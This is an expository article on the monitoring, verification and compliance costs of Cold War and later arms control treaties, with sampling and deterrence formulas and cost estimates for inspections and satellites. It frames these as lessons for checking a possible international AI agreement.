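# The cost of verifying treaties, and what checking an AI agreement would demand of states

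## What checking a treaty involves and who bears the cost

A state that joins a treaty limiting or banning weapons usually wants a way to check whether the other members are complying. States developed methods for this during the Cold War, first for nuclear weapons, and later extended them to tanks and chemical weapons. These methods require satellites, inspectors and a lot of paperwork, and governments have to show foreigners places they would rather keep closed. An international agreement on AI would face the same problem of checking compliance, and most of the evidence on what that costs comes from arms control.

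*Monitoring* is collecting information about what a treaty party is doing. *Verification* is using monitoring and other evidence to judge whether that party is keeping the treaty. *Compliance* is keeping the treaty, and *compliance costs* are what a state spends or gives up to meet its own obligations and to show that it is meeting them.

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2010), a report for the US Congress, describes a process that starts with the treaty's wording, which determines what analysts should look for. Monitoring comes next, then analysis, in which specialists sort the images and signals and compare sources. Political leaders then decide whether the result amounts to compliance. Woolf is blunt that this decision is political, because the data nearly always leave some doubt and somebody has to decide how much it matters. If the leaders think the result does not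 amount to compliance, they have to choose a response, from a private question to leaving the treaty.

Most of the information used to verify the big nuclear treaties came from *national technical means*, which are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state runs itself to observe others without entering their territory. Treaties add ways to get information that satellites cannot supply. A *declaration* is a state's formal report of the items, sites or activities a treaty covers. An *on-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place under the treaty, and the state that receives them is the *host state*. Some treaties also allow *continuous monitoring*, in which inspectors, cameras or sensors stay at a site permanently, or a *challenge inspection*, which one party can request at short notice when it suspects another of a violation.

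### The treaties

Most experience of verifying treaties comes from a handful of agreements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their medium- and shorter-range ground-launched missiles. It was the first treaty to open military sites in both countries to extensive inspections, and it collapsed in 2019 after a dispute over a Russian cruise missile.

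START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, roughly halved the number of warheads on American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. Until it expired in December 2009, inspectors tracked weapons from their entry into service to their destruction. New START replaced it in 2011, limiting each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and using simpler, cheaper checks. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had still not begun to negotiate a replacement in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

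The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The number of parties rose to 30 after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. The parties inspected one another under annual quotas.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs *safeguards*, its system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus document for the third time in a row, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York*.

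The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons, but its members have never agreed on a protocol for checking compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the most elaborate inspection systems of any treaty. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites.

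The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree how many inspections a wider ban would need. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear tests in every environment and has a worldwide network of sensors to detect them, but it has never entered into force.

### One missile, from factory to verdict

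While New START was working normally, each new solid-fuelled intercontinental missile that Russia built at its Votkinsk factory came under the treaty as soon as it left the plant. It carried a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before the missile left and again when it arrived. The standard forms, which the US Department of Defense published, have fields for the identifier, a location's name and coordinates, and the date of a change. Such a notice costs almost nothing to send and saves the other side a good deal of searching by satellite.

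A missile's warheads counted towards the limit of 1,550 once the missile was on a launcher at a base. Twice a year Russia declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base open to inspection. Up to ten times a year, the United States could send a team to check the figures at a base, which the team named only after landing in Russia. At the base, Russian escorts told the inspectors how many re-entry vehicles (the cones that each hold one warhead) were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. Russia could cover the cones to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. At most ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it was useful because Russia didn't know which missiles the Americans would choose.

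If the missile later went into storage, another notice removed its warheads from the count. A further eight inspections a year covered stored missiles and confirmed that scrapped equipment had been scrapped.

Each government then judged for itself whether the other had complied. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, stress that the treaties between Washington and Moscow never created an independent referee. The treaties set up a commission where the two sides could question each other, but it worked only when both attended.

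After February 2023 Russia stopped taking part in New START verification and no longer sent notices or declarations. It had been refusing inspections since 2022. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows what the department could still conclude without this information. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year, so it was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had kept to the limit. The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not find that the noncompliance threatened US national security.

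The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) points out that this assessment rested on national technical means. Satellites and signals intelligence could apparently rule out a large breach but not determine whether there had been a small one. Declarations and inspections would have helped, though the State Department conceded that even these would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number.

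Compliance with a total ban is easier to judge. In May 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles under the INF Treaty. The cover of Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, shows the American and Soviet team chiefs signing the same inspection report. After that nobody had to count SS-20s, because a single sighting would have shown a violation.

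### The kinds of cost

In *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, Krass (1996) examined what the treaties signed at the end of the Cold War were costing the United States. He found that most of the spending falls between signature and the first few years after a treaty enters into force, when a state pays for research, trains its inspectors, rehearses inspections at its own bases and destroys the weapons it has promised to give up. These are one-time costs. The recurring costs (inspection quotas, escort duty and keeping the data current) are lower each year but last as long as the treaty does. Chemical weapons are an exception, because destroying the stockpiles safely continues long after those early years.

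Even one-time costs can be hard to attribute to a treaty. Before START, the US Defense Department planned a study of how to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors without polluting. START turned out not to require the United States to destroy any missiles, but the Air Force still needed the study because Congress had ordered it to dispose of obsolete missiles cleanly. The money for the study could reasonably be counted as a cost of arms control or left out.

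Krass reports that hosting an inspection generally costs more than carrying one out, because the host has to prepare the whole site so that inspectors see what the treaty entitles them to see and nothing else. The host assumes that most of the inspectors are trained intelligence officers. The inspectors mostly have to travel and look.

Treaties also settle who pays for logistics. Under New START, the host fed, housed and transported visiting inspectors at its own expense. For permanent monitoring posts, START required the inspecting side to pay for its monitors' lodging, utilities and flights. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 14 to the Inspection Protocol*, each side listed every quarter what it had provided to the other, including aircraft fuel, telephone lines and medical evacuations. If the services in a category were comparable in quantity and quality, neither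 side paid; otherwise, the side that had spent more billed the other for the difference, payable within 30 days. This arrangement suits two states that inspect each other to a similar extent, but it would work poorly for a treaty in which a few members do nearly all the inspecting.

Some of the burden falls on companies. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch on a privately owned rocket plant at Magna, Utah, and the Chemical Weapons Convention applied to much more of private industry. Krass observes that negotiators gave these burdens little weight while they were focused on ridding the world of chemical weapons, and that governments noticed them only as the costs became clear.

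Inspections also reveal secrets, a loss that does not appear in any budget. An inspector who counts warheads may also learn how a base works, and one who visits a factory may learn something a competitor would pay for. A state also gains, because its own inspectors learn things abroad. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment tried to find out whether the loss or the gain was larger for the United States and could not get an answer. Krass doubts that anyone in government had one, because the two cannot be measured in a common unit. This makes it easy for opponents of a treaty to call the loss enormous and for supporters to dismiss it.

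### Hidden costs

Published totals omit some of the costs of verification. The On-Site Inspection Agency, the US body that sent inspectors abroad and escorted foreign ones at home, left most of its staff costs out of its budget. It treated serving military personnel as free because they would have drawn the same pay doing something else. Krass thinks it more consistent to count the salaries, and he seems right, because an officer escorting Russians around a missile base can't do other work at the same time. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found other costs missing from the INF accounts, including FBI counterintelligence work, staff on loan from other agencies, and the committees that argued over compliance. Krass estimates that such hidden costs add a few percent to the explicit ones. That seems low if they include salaries, since inspection is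 mostly staff time.

Satellites are a bigger gap in the accounts. Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run them even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence anyway. Cold War officials therefore treated treaty monitoring as a free by-product. Krass considers this roughly right for those years, when the satellites were already watching Soviet forces, but less so for the 1990s, when treaty commitments multiplied and general monitoring of the Russian military shrank. The intelligence agencies have always refused to estimate how much of their spending goes to monitoring treaties, or to let anyone else see an estimate. Krass guessed that it was at most a tenth of the main agencies' budgets, which was about as much as the United States spent on inspections and all other cooperative measures.

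A useful measure of what verification costs a state is how much it would save if the treaty ended. It would save almost nothing on a satellite that would photograph the same base anyway, but the full price of one it built or redirected to check the treaty. A country with no satellites cannot count satellite monitoring as free.

### Who does the inspecting

Many agreements have no inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

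*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses the Centre's database to sort 99 verified compliance mechanisms, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, into three models by who does the checking. States may inspect each other (party-on-party), as under New START. A treaty may create its own *inspectorate*, an international body whose staff check compliance on behalf of all parties, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW. Or it may assign the work to an existing body, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA.

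They report that bilateral treaties use party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time, and that multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, against 4.9% for bilateral ones. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, give the counts behind these figures, and the counts are of mechanisms. A treaty like START, with its many kinds of inspection, therefore weighs far more than a treaty with a single one. (They also find the 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements, where Andersson Sundén and colleagues have 33.)

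| Who inspects | Bilateral treaties (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral treaties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| A new or existing institution | 3 (4.9%) | 18 (47.4%) |

The percentages imply that, of the 18 institutional mechanisms in multilateral treaties, ten belong to bodies that the treaty created and eight to bodies that already existed. The headline figures somewhat obscure the fact that states inspecting each other is the most common arrangement even in multilateral treaties.

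As more states join a treaty, the number of pairs that might inspect each other grows much faster than the number of parties. Two states form one pair, the 30 parties to the CFE Treaty form 435, and the 158 states that had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention by the mid-1990s form more than 12,000. No one could schedule mutual inspections on that scale, whereas an inspectorate needs only one relationship with each member. The CFE parties managed without an inspectorate because Europe was still close to being two blocs. The treaty's *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992) allow a team to include inspectors from several states, and the United States saved money by sharing teams with its NATO allies.

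Verification by a neutral body also has a political advantage, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, because a government can't as easily dismiss its findings as politically motivated. Neutrality ought to matter most when a state is accused of a violation, and the pattern of challenge inspections fits this. Chennery and colleagues find that institutions carry out nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data but only about a fifth of all mechanisms, though 13 is a small sample.

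Neutral inspectors do not guarantee a thorough inspection. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on criteria such as how much access inspectors get and whether a host can refuse them. The top three were START, with 58.7, New START and INF, all treaties in which two rivals inspected each other. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little, but this gap is wide. They argue that Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand strict checks and equal power to insist on them, which is seldom true of larger groups of states. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial exception, since it involved several governments and relied on IAEA inspectors but still scored 48.8.

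Who pays also depends on the model. When states inspect each other, each funds its own inspectors and escorts, and a poor member may never inspect anyone. An inspectorate spreads the cost among its members through *assessed contributions*, the shares of its budget they must pay, so a state with no satellites or trained inspectors still benefits from the visits and findings. Under either model, the host pays for its own preparations.

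## Deciding how much certainty to pay for

Woolf notes that no treaty is 100% verifiable, because some cheating may go unnoticed until it does harm. Before a government can budget for checking a treaty, it therefore has to decide which violations it must catch, how soon, and how sure it wants to be of catching them. These choices can change the cost by a factor of ten or more.

### Which violations matter, and how soon

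American officials usually start with the *militarily significant violation*, meaning one that could undermine the security of the other parties. *Effective verification* is the ability to detect such a violation in time to respond and offset the threat. How early a country must detect a violation depends on how quickly it can respond. A country that would need two years to build offsetting forces has to learn of a violation two years before the violation becomes dangerous, while a country with spare missiles in storage can find out later.

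In the 1970s the United States called this standard "adequate verification". Reagan's officials thought it too lax. They believed the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that tolerating these breaches would hurt the United States politically. Their new term, "effective verification", was supposed to cover these smaller breaches too. Woolf finds that the two standards looked much the same once officials had to defend a treaty. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate for Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence". He meant that the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily meaningful force in the field for long without the United States getting some sign of it.

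Applying the standard requires guessing how the other side would cheat, and the guess tends to follow the politics of the day. Cold War analysts imagined elaborate schemes for hiding Soviet missiles, and American negotiators sought INF and START provisions that would expose such schemes. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that a new treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification because neither side had any interest in evading it.

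The IAEA uses numbers instead. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A *timeliness goal* is how quickly inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing. For highly enriched uranium the goal is one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It is longer for low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich further.

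The timeliness goals determine how often inspectors visit and how much they check. If inspectors miss a goal, the IAEA is less able to vouch for the material, though the delay doesn't show whether any was diverted. The IAEA applied these goals in July 2025 when it told Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

### What a given chance of detection costs

Suppose a treaty covers N declared sites, a state is violating it at r of them, and inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. If a visit to a violating site always exposes the violation, the chance of detection is

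P = 1 − C(N−r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that miss every violating site.

With 100 sites and two in violation, the fraction simplifies to (100 − n)(99 − n)/9,900. Thirty visits leave a 49% chance of missing both sites and a 51% chance of finding at least one. The table prices each visit at $60,000, Krass's average from an official projection for American INF inspections. That price is about 35 years old and excludes the host's costs.

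| Visits | Chance of detection | Cost | Cost per percentage point gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51% | $1.8 million | about $35,000 |
| 69 | 91% | $4.1 million | about $60,000 |
| 90 | 99% | $5.4 million | about $150,000 |

The last few percentage points of certainty are expensive, but the cost depends more on the size of the violation inspectors need to detect. For about a 90% chance of detection, they need 90 visits if one site is in violation, 69 if two are, and 20 if ten are. A government willing to tolerate violations at fewer than ten sites therefore pays $1.2 million, while one that wants to catch a violation at two sites pays $4.1 million.

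Detecting a violation sooner costs even more. The 69 visits could be spread over a year, but if the government wants the same 91% chance within any given month, it needs 69 visits every month, or 828 a year, at about $50 million. A government willing to wait longer can make fewer visits. Thirty visits a year, with a new random selection of sites each year, have a 76% chance of exposing a continuing two-site violation within two years and an 88% chance within three.

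### How much detection deters

A government that wants to prevent cheating doesn't need to be certain of catching it. Let p be the chance of detection, G what a state gains from cheating undetected, and L what it loses if caught. Cheating then brings an expected (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

p > G / (G + L)

A credible penalty can replace a lot of inspecting. If the loss from getting caught equals the gain from cheating, p has to exceed 50%, which takes 30 visits in the 100-site example. If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to exceed only 10%, which takes six visits and costs $360,000. If the loss is only a ninth of the gain, p has to exceed 90%, and inspectors again need 69 visits.

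Woolf describes another deterrent that the formula leaves out. To hide a violation, a state may have to build or alter facilities, and it may end up with weapons it trusts less. Both effects reduce G before any inspection.

One serious gap in the model, though, is that it covers only declared sites. According to Krass, Iraq built and ran a huge secret weapons programme for more than ten years while IAEA inspectors routinely visited its declared nuclear facilities and reported nothing wrong. More visits to the same facilities would probably not have revealed the programme.

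Inspectors can also visit a violating site and miss the violation. If that happens half the time, the chance of detecting a violation with the 69 visits falls from 91% to 57%, and visiting all 100 sites raises it only to 75%.

The threshold also depends on the penalty for cheating. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet violations because it lacked either the weapons or the will to respond. If they were right, L was close to zero and the threshold close to 100%, so no affordable amount of inspection would have deterred anyone. Nobody can measure G and L with much confidence either, so the formula is better for judging whether a change would raise or lower the threshold than for setting an inspection quota.

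### Three inspections or seven

Governments have rarely set inspection quotas by calculation. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

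*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for designing limits on AI, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five might not have resolved the dispute. Later that year they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground tests.

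A rough calculation suggests that the difference between three and seven inspections may have mattered little. Suppose 50 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and one of them was a bomb. Three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and seven a 14% chance. By the deterrence formula, the four extra inspections would have prevented a test only if Soviet leaders thought getting caught was between about six and sixteen times as bad as a secret test was good. The 50 is invented, and real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, which would have raised both chances. Still, without an agreement there were no inspections at all, and both countries kept testing underground until the early 1990s.

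### Measuring a bomb with a cable

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the limit for about the next 15 years without any formal policing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside*. The treaty remained unratified, and the Reagan administration insisted that it could not be effectively verified without a measuring technique called CORRTEX.

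To use CORRTEX, a crew drills a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and runs a coaxial cable down it. When the bomb goes off, the shock front spreads through the rock and crushes the cable. Instruments record how fast the crushing advances, which shows how much energy the bomb released.

Krass reports that CORRTEX's promoters claimed an uncertainty of 30% for tests above 50 kilotons, compared with 50% for distant seismographs. By those figures, for a 150-kiloton test, nine in ten CORRTEX readings would fall between 115 and 195 kilotons, and nine in ten seismic readings between 100 and 225. Most professional seismologists thought the real improvement was marginal at best. In 1988 the two governments tried both methods on two explosions of known size. The US government never released the results, but press leaks suggested that the methods performed about equally well.

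The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1990 that monitoring Soviet tests this way would cost $85–200 million to set up and $50–100 million a year to run, assuming two to six large tests annually. The running costs work out to about $17–25 million per test, as much as roughly 300 to 400 INF inspections. Much of the money would have paid for specialists from the nuclear weapons laboratories, who would have needed to spend about ten weeks at the Soviet test site before each explosion. Krass found that nobody at the Senate's ratification hearings had asked what the monitoring would cost.

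He calls the result "a textbook example of verification overkill", and his case is strong. Nobody had plausibly explained how the Soviet Union could gain a military advantage from the extra seismic error. The error also made cheating risky, because Soviet planners could not know in advance whether American seismographs would place an oversized test above or below the legal limit. Twenty years of seismic records already indicated that the Soviet Union was complying.

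The best defence of CORRTEX is that it got the treaty ratified in 1990, after 16 years, but the treaty only confirmed a limit that both sides were already observing. CORRTEX was also no help towards a complete ban, which requires detecting small secret tests, because it works only on large tests announced in advance. Moratoria on testing soon left the American teams with nothing to measure, and by the mid-1990s the United States was paying about $4 million a year to keep them on standby.

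### The argument over high standards

The Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon worried only about militarily significant cheating. The pressure for stricter verification was political. The newspaper quotes Robert Einhorn of the State Department, who wrote that a treaty needing legislative approval had to meet higher standards of verifiability than American security would require if there were no treaty. One Pentagon official felt bound to use every inspection right, however costly, so that people wouldn't say the United States wasn't serious about verification.

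There are decent reasons for asking more of a treaty than of ordinary intelligence work, even if Einhorn's observation makes the practice sound irrational. A country that keeps a treaty gives up weapons it would otherwise have had, so a secret Soviet missile does more harm under a treaty than without one. Krass counts false assurance among the real drawbacks of arms control. He also thinks a government's attitude to inspections is informative in itself. Gorbachev's acceptance of intrusive visits persuaded many people that he wanted to cooperate, and Iraq's efforts to mislead inspectors suggested the opposite.

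The objection to requiring near-certainty is that no treaty can provide it, so anyone who dislikes a treaty can always ask for more. Daley describes how this can become a cycle in which each extra measure of assurance exposes more secrets, governments respond by limiting access, and domestic opponents use the resulting doubt to demand still more assurance.

Both sides of this argument can be right, but about different weapons. If cheating would matter only when a state hid hundreds of missiles, a loose standard is enough, and insisting on a tight one may lose a useful treaty. A loose standard may do more harm than good if a small hidden stock could be decisive. The choice is hardest when a small stock could matter and inspectors would struggle to recognise it, as with germ weapons.

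### A convention with no verification

The Biological Weapons Convention bans almost no material or technology outright. Under its *general purpose criterion*, as CBW Events explains in *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a state may hold any relevant material or technology for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose, and anything else is illegal. An inspector therefore has to judge what a laboratory's equipment is for. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists now believe true verification may be impossible because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. In terms of the sampling formula, inspectors could visit a site where a violation is taking place and still fail to detect it.

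Governments nevertheless spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The draft combined declarations, site visits and challenge investigations. Its supporters hoped it would deter governments from making germ weapons by making them less sure that they could hide the weapons.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) mainly objects that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Arms Control Association reported that Mahley also said the protocol would "do little" to deter, and that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The negotiations stopped, though some observers thought they would have failed anyway because other states were holding out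 for terms that would have weakened the convention.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the protocol with. It probably fell short of effective verification, since a clean inspection report would have proved little. But to improve on having no inspections, it needed only to make cheating somewhat riskier, and a small chance of detection can deter a state that has a lot to lose. Mahley argued that the protocol would not add even that much risk, and nobody has been able to test his claim.

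The convention has no verification, and its record supports both camps. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for years, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. But germ weapons have not spread the way many people feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention a major part of the credit.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American resistance, but little came of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a long-time observer of the convention's meetings, describes a follow-up lunchtime event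 in Geneva that December, where a senior American official mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI. The working group also failed to finish its report that month and had to continue into 2026.

By February 2026 the delegates had agreed that the convention's next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to study compliance and verification. They did not agree on what it should study. The United States wanted to confine verification to the convention's first two articles, which contain the basic ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks, while many others wanted wider coverage. Delegates also disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding. The working group decides by consensus, so a single government can block the whole text, and Iran and Russia had both raised objections.

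The August session ended with 93.5% of the draft settled, at least informally, and five working days left, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Delegates had agreed on almost all the wording about what the new group would discuss on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process risked "imploding".

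The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told delegates by video that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance. Even if the delegates finish the text, it will only commit governments to more talks on what verification might involve.

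## What satellites, inspections and permanent posts cost

A large American photographic satellite cost about $1.5 billion in 1990, and sending a team to inspect a Soviet missile base cost about $60,000. Neither can replace the other, because a satellite can photograph every base in Russia but not the inside of a building, while a team can look inside buildings but only at one base per visit. Most of the public evidence on prices dates from around 1990, when the United States was negotiating several treaties at once and Congress wanted to know what the treaties would cost. Adjusted for US consumer price inflation, a 1990 dollar is worth about $2.50 in 2026, a 1995 dollar about $2.20 and a 2001 dollar about $1.90.

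### Satellites

The US government keeps the price of its spy satellites secret, so analysts have to estimate it. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) compares the KH-11, a photographic satellite, with the Space Telescope, which was similar in size and basic operation. On that basis, a KH-11 cost $1.25–1.75 billion including the launch ($3.1–4.4 billion in 2026 dollars). A Lacrosse satellite, which uses radar to produce images at night and through cloud, cost $0.5–1 billion ($1.3–2.5 billion). A KH-11 lasted three or four years, so each year of service cost roughly $400 million, or $1 billion in 2026 dollars.

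Watching a place constantly is far more expensive than photographing it now and then. A satellite at height H can see the ground out to about √(2RH), where R is the Earth's radius. At 500 kilometres up, that is about 2,600 kilometres, so eight satellites spaced evenly around one orbit can keep a point below them continuously in view. But the Earth's rotation carries the point out of view after three or four hours. Constant coverage therefore takes four such rings, or 32 satellites, all with radar to see through clouds. If each lasts four years, the owner has to launch eight a year. A higher orbit would need only about 15 satellites. The Congressional Budget Office put the extra cost at $5–15 billion a year ($13–38 billion in 2026 dollars).

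Few treaty limits call for anything like this. Limits on mobile missiles come closest, since a launcher can drive away between two satellite passes. A total ban is much easier on the satellites. Under the INF Treaty, according to Krass, American satellites made special checks of the bases for Russia's SS-25 missiles only six times a year, which hardly disturbed their other work. Warheads are the hard case, because they are so much smaller than the missiles that carry them, as GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) points out. (GAO is the General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004.)

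No government publishes how much of its satellite spending goes to verifying treaties. American intelligence agencies say they have to withhold the figure to protect their sources and methods. Krass partly accepts this but doesn't see why a single total would give anything away. The figure would also be hard to calculate, because one photograph of a missile base may be useful to a treaty analyst, a war planner and somebody estimating the Russian defence budget, and there is no correct way to divide its cost among them.

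The Congressional Budget Office noted that legislators who would not pay for "spy satellites" might agree to pay for "verification satellites", although the difference is somewhat artificial. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, some senators reportedly wanted to raise the number of imaging satellites from two or three to between five and twelve. The fleet did not grow, and by 1995 budget cuts were shrinking it by almost half, but the remaining satellites collected at least as much data because sensors and computers had improved.

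Congress has since tried and failed to get long-term cost figures for monitoring. Its defence act for fiscal 2018 required a plan for detecting and monitoring nuclear weapons and materials, including costs over ten years. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, wrote the plan but left out the costs. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), agency officials said they did so because the president's budget covers only five years and no agency controls another's spending. GAO's auditors replied that Congress had asked for costs, not budgets, and that the agency already made long-term estimates for other programmes. The agency planned no further action.

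In 1996 Krass guessed that treaties took at most a tenth of the budgets of the three main agencies: the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the satellites, at an estimated $7 billion a year; the National Security Agency, which handles intercepted signals, at $3.5 billion; and the Central Imagery Office, at a planned $300 million. A tenth of the total was about $1 billion a year ($2.2 billion in 2026 dollars). No measurement supports the 10%, and if the true share was 2%, the figure falls to about $200 million. He had a firmer range for the American network that listens for nuclear explosions, which cost $10–100 million a year.

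### Pictures and air samples for everyone else

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 gave countries without satellites a way to look at their neighbours. Members could fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory, and any member could buy the images from any flight. Krass reports that the United States set aside $94 million in 1992 and 1993, mostly to convert three aircraft, and that each flight would cost $100,000–150,000 to operate ($220,000–330,000 in 2026 dollars). The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

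Commercial satellites now do much of the same job. Several companies sell images that show details about 30 centimetres (one foot) across. The Congressional Budget Office thought in 1990 that a resolution of two to ten feet was enough to detect every kind of weapon limited by START and CFE, though perhaps not to tell similar ones apart. Commercial images now meet that standard, which only the superpowers' satellites used to meet. Another company, Planet, photographs nearly all of Earth's land every day in less detail. In 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, used its images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in western China.

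Prices for satellite pictures vary with the level of detail and the urgency. If a new high-resolution picture of one site cost $3,000, monthly pictures of 100 sites would cost $3.6 million a year, plus analysts' salaries. A small country could afford that. But the buyer depends on the seller and on the seller's government. In March 2025 the United States briefly cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government was paying for.

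Some violations leave traces in the air. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, and under it the world was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Research stations had been measuring the gas for decades. To get from concentrations to emissions, scientists use a simple balance:

E = ΔB + B/τ

Here E is the year's emissions, B is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, ΔB is the change in B over the year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, roughly 50 years. If emissions are falling as they should, B declines at a predictable rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that somebody was releasing an extra 13,000 tonnes a year.

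Locating the source required monitoring stations downwind. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with models of the wind. They traced about 7,000 extra tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. China cracked down, and global emissions fell sharply in 2019.

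The stations already existed for ozone and climate research, so the discovery cost the treaty's members almost nothing extra. But about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first published report, and the stations could not locate the source of roughly half the increase. The method also works only if a violation releases something that lasts for years and spreads around the globe.

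### What a visit costs

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of an inspection by adding up staff time and transport. A team of ten is away for up to seven days and spends as long again preparing, reporting back and resting, which costs $35,000 at $250 per person per day. Transport adds $12,000 to $80,000. The office expected the INF Treaty's short-notice inspections of Soviet bases to cost $10–20 million in total from 1991 to 2001. A year later the official estimate had fallen to $7.5 million, or $60,000 a visit ($145,000 in 2026 dollars). Krass takes the lower estimate from GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), an audit of how the United States was carrying out the treaty.

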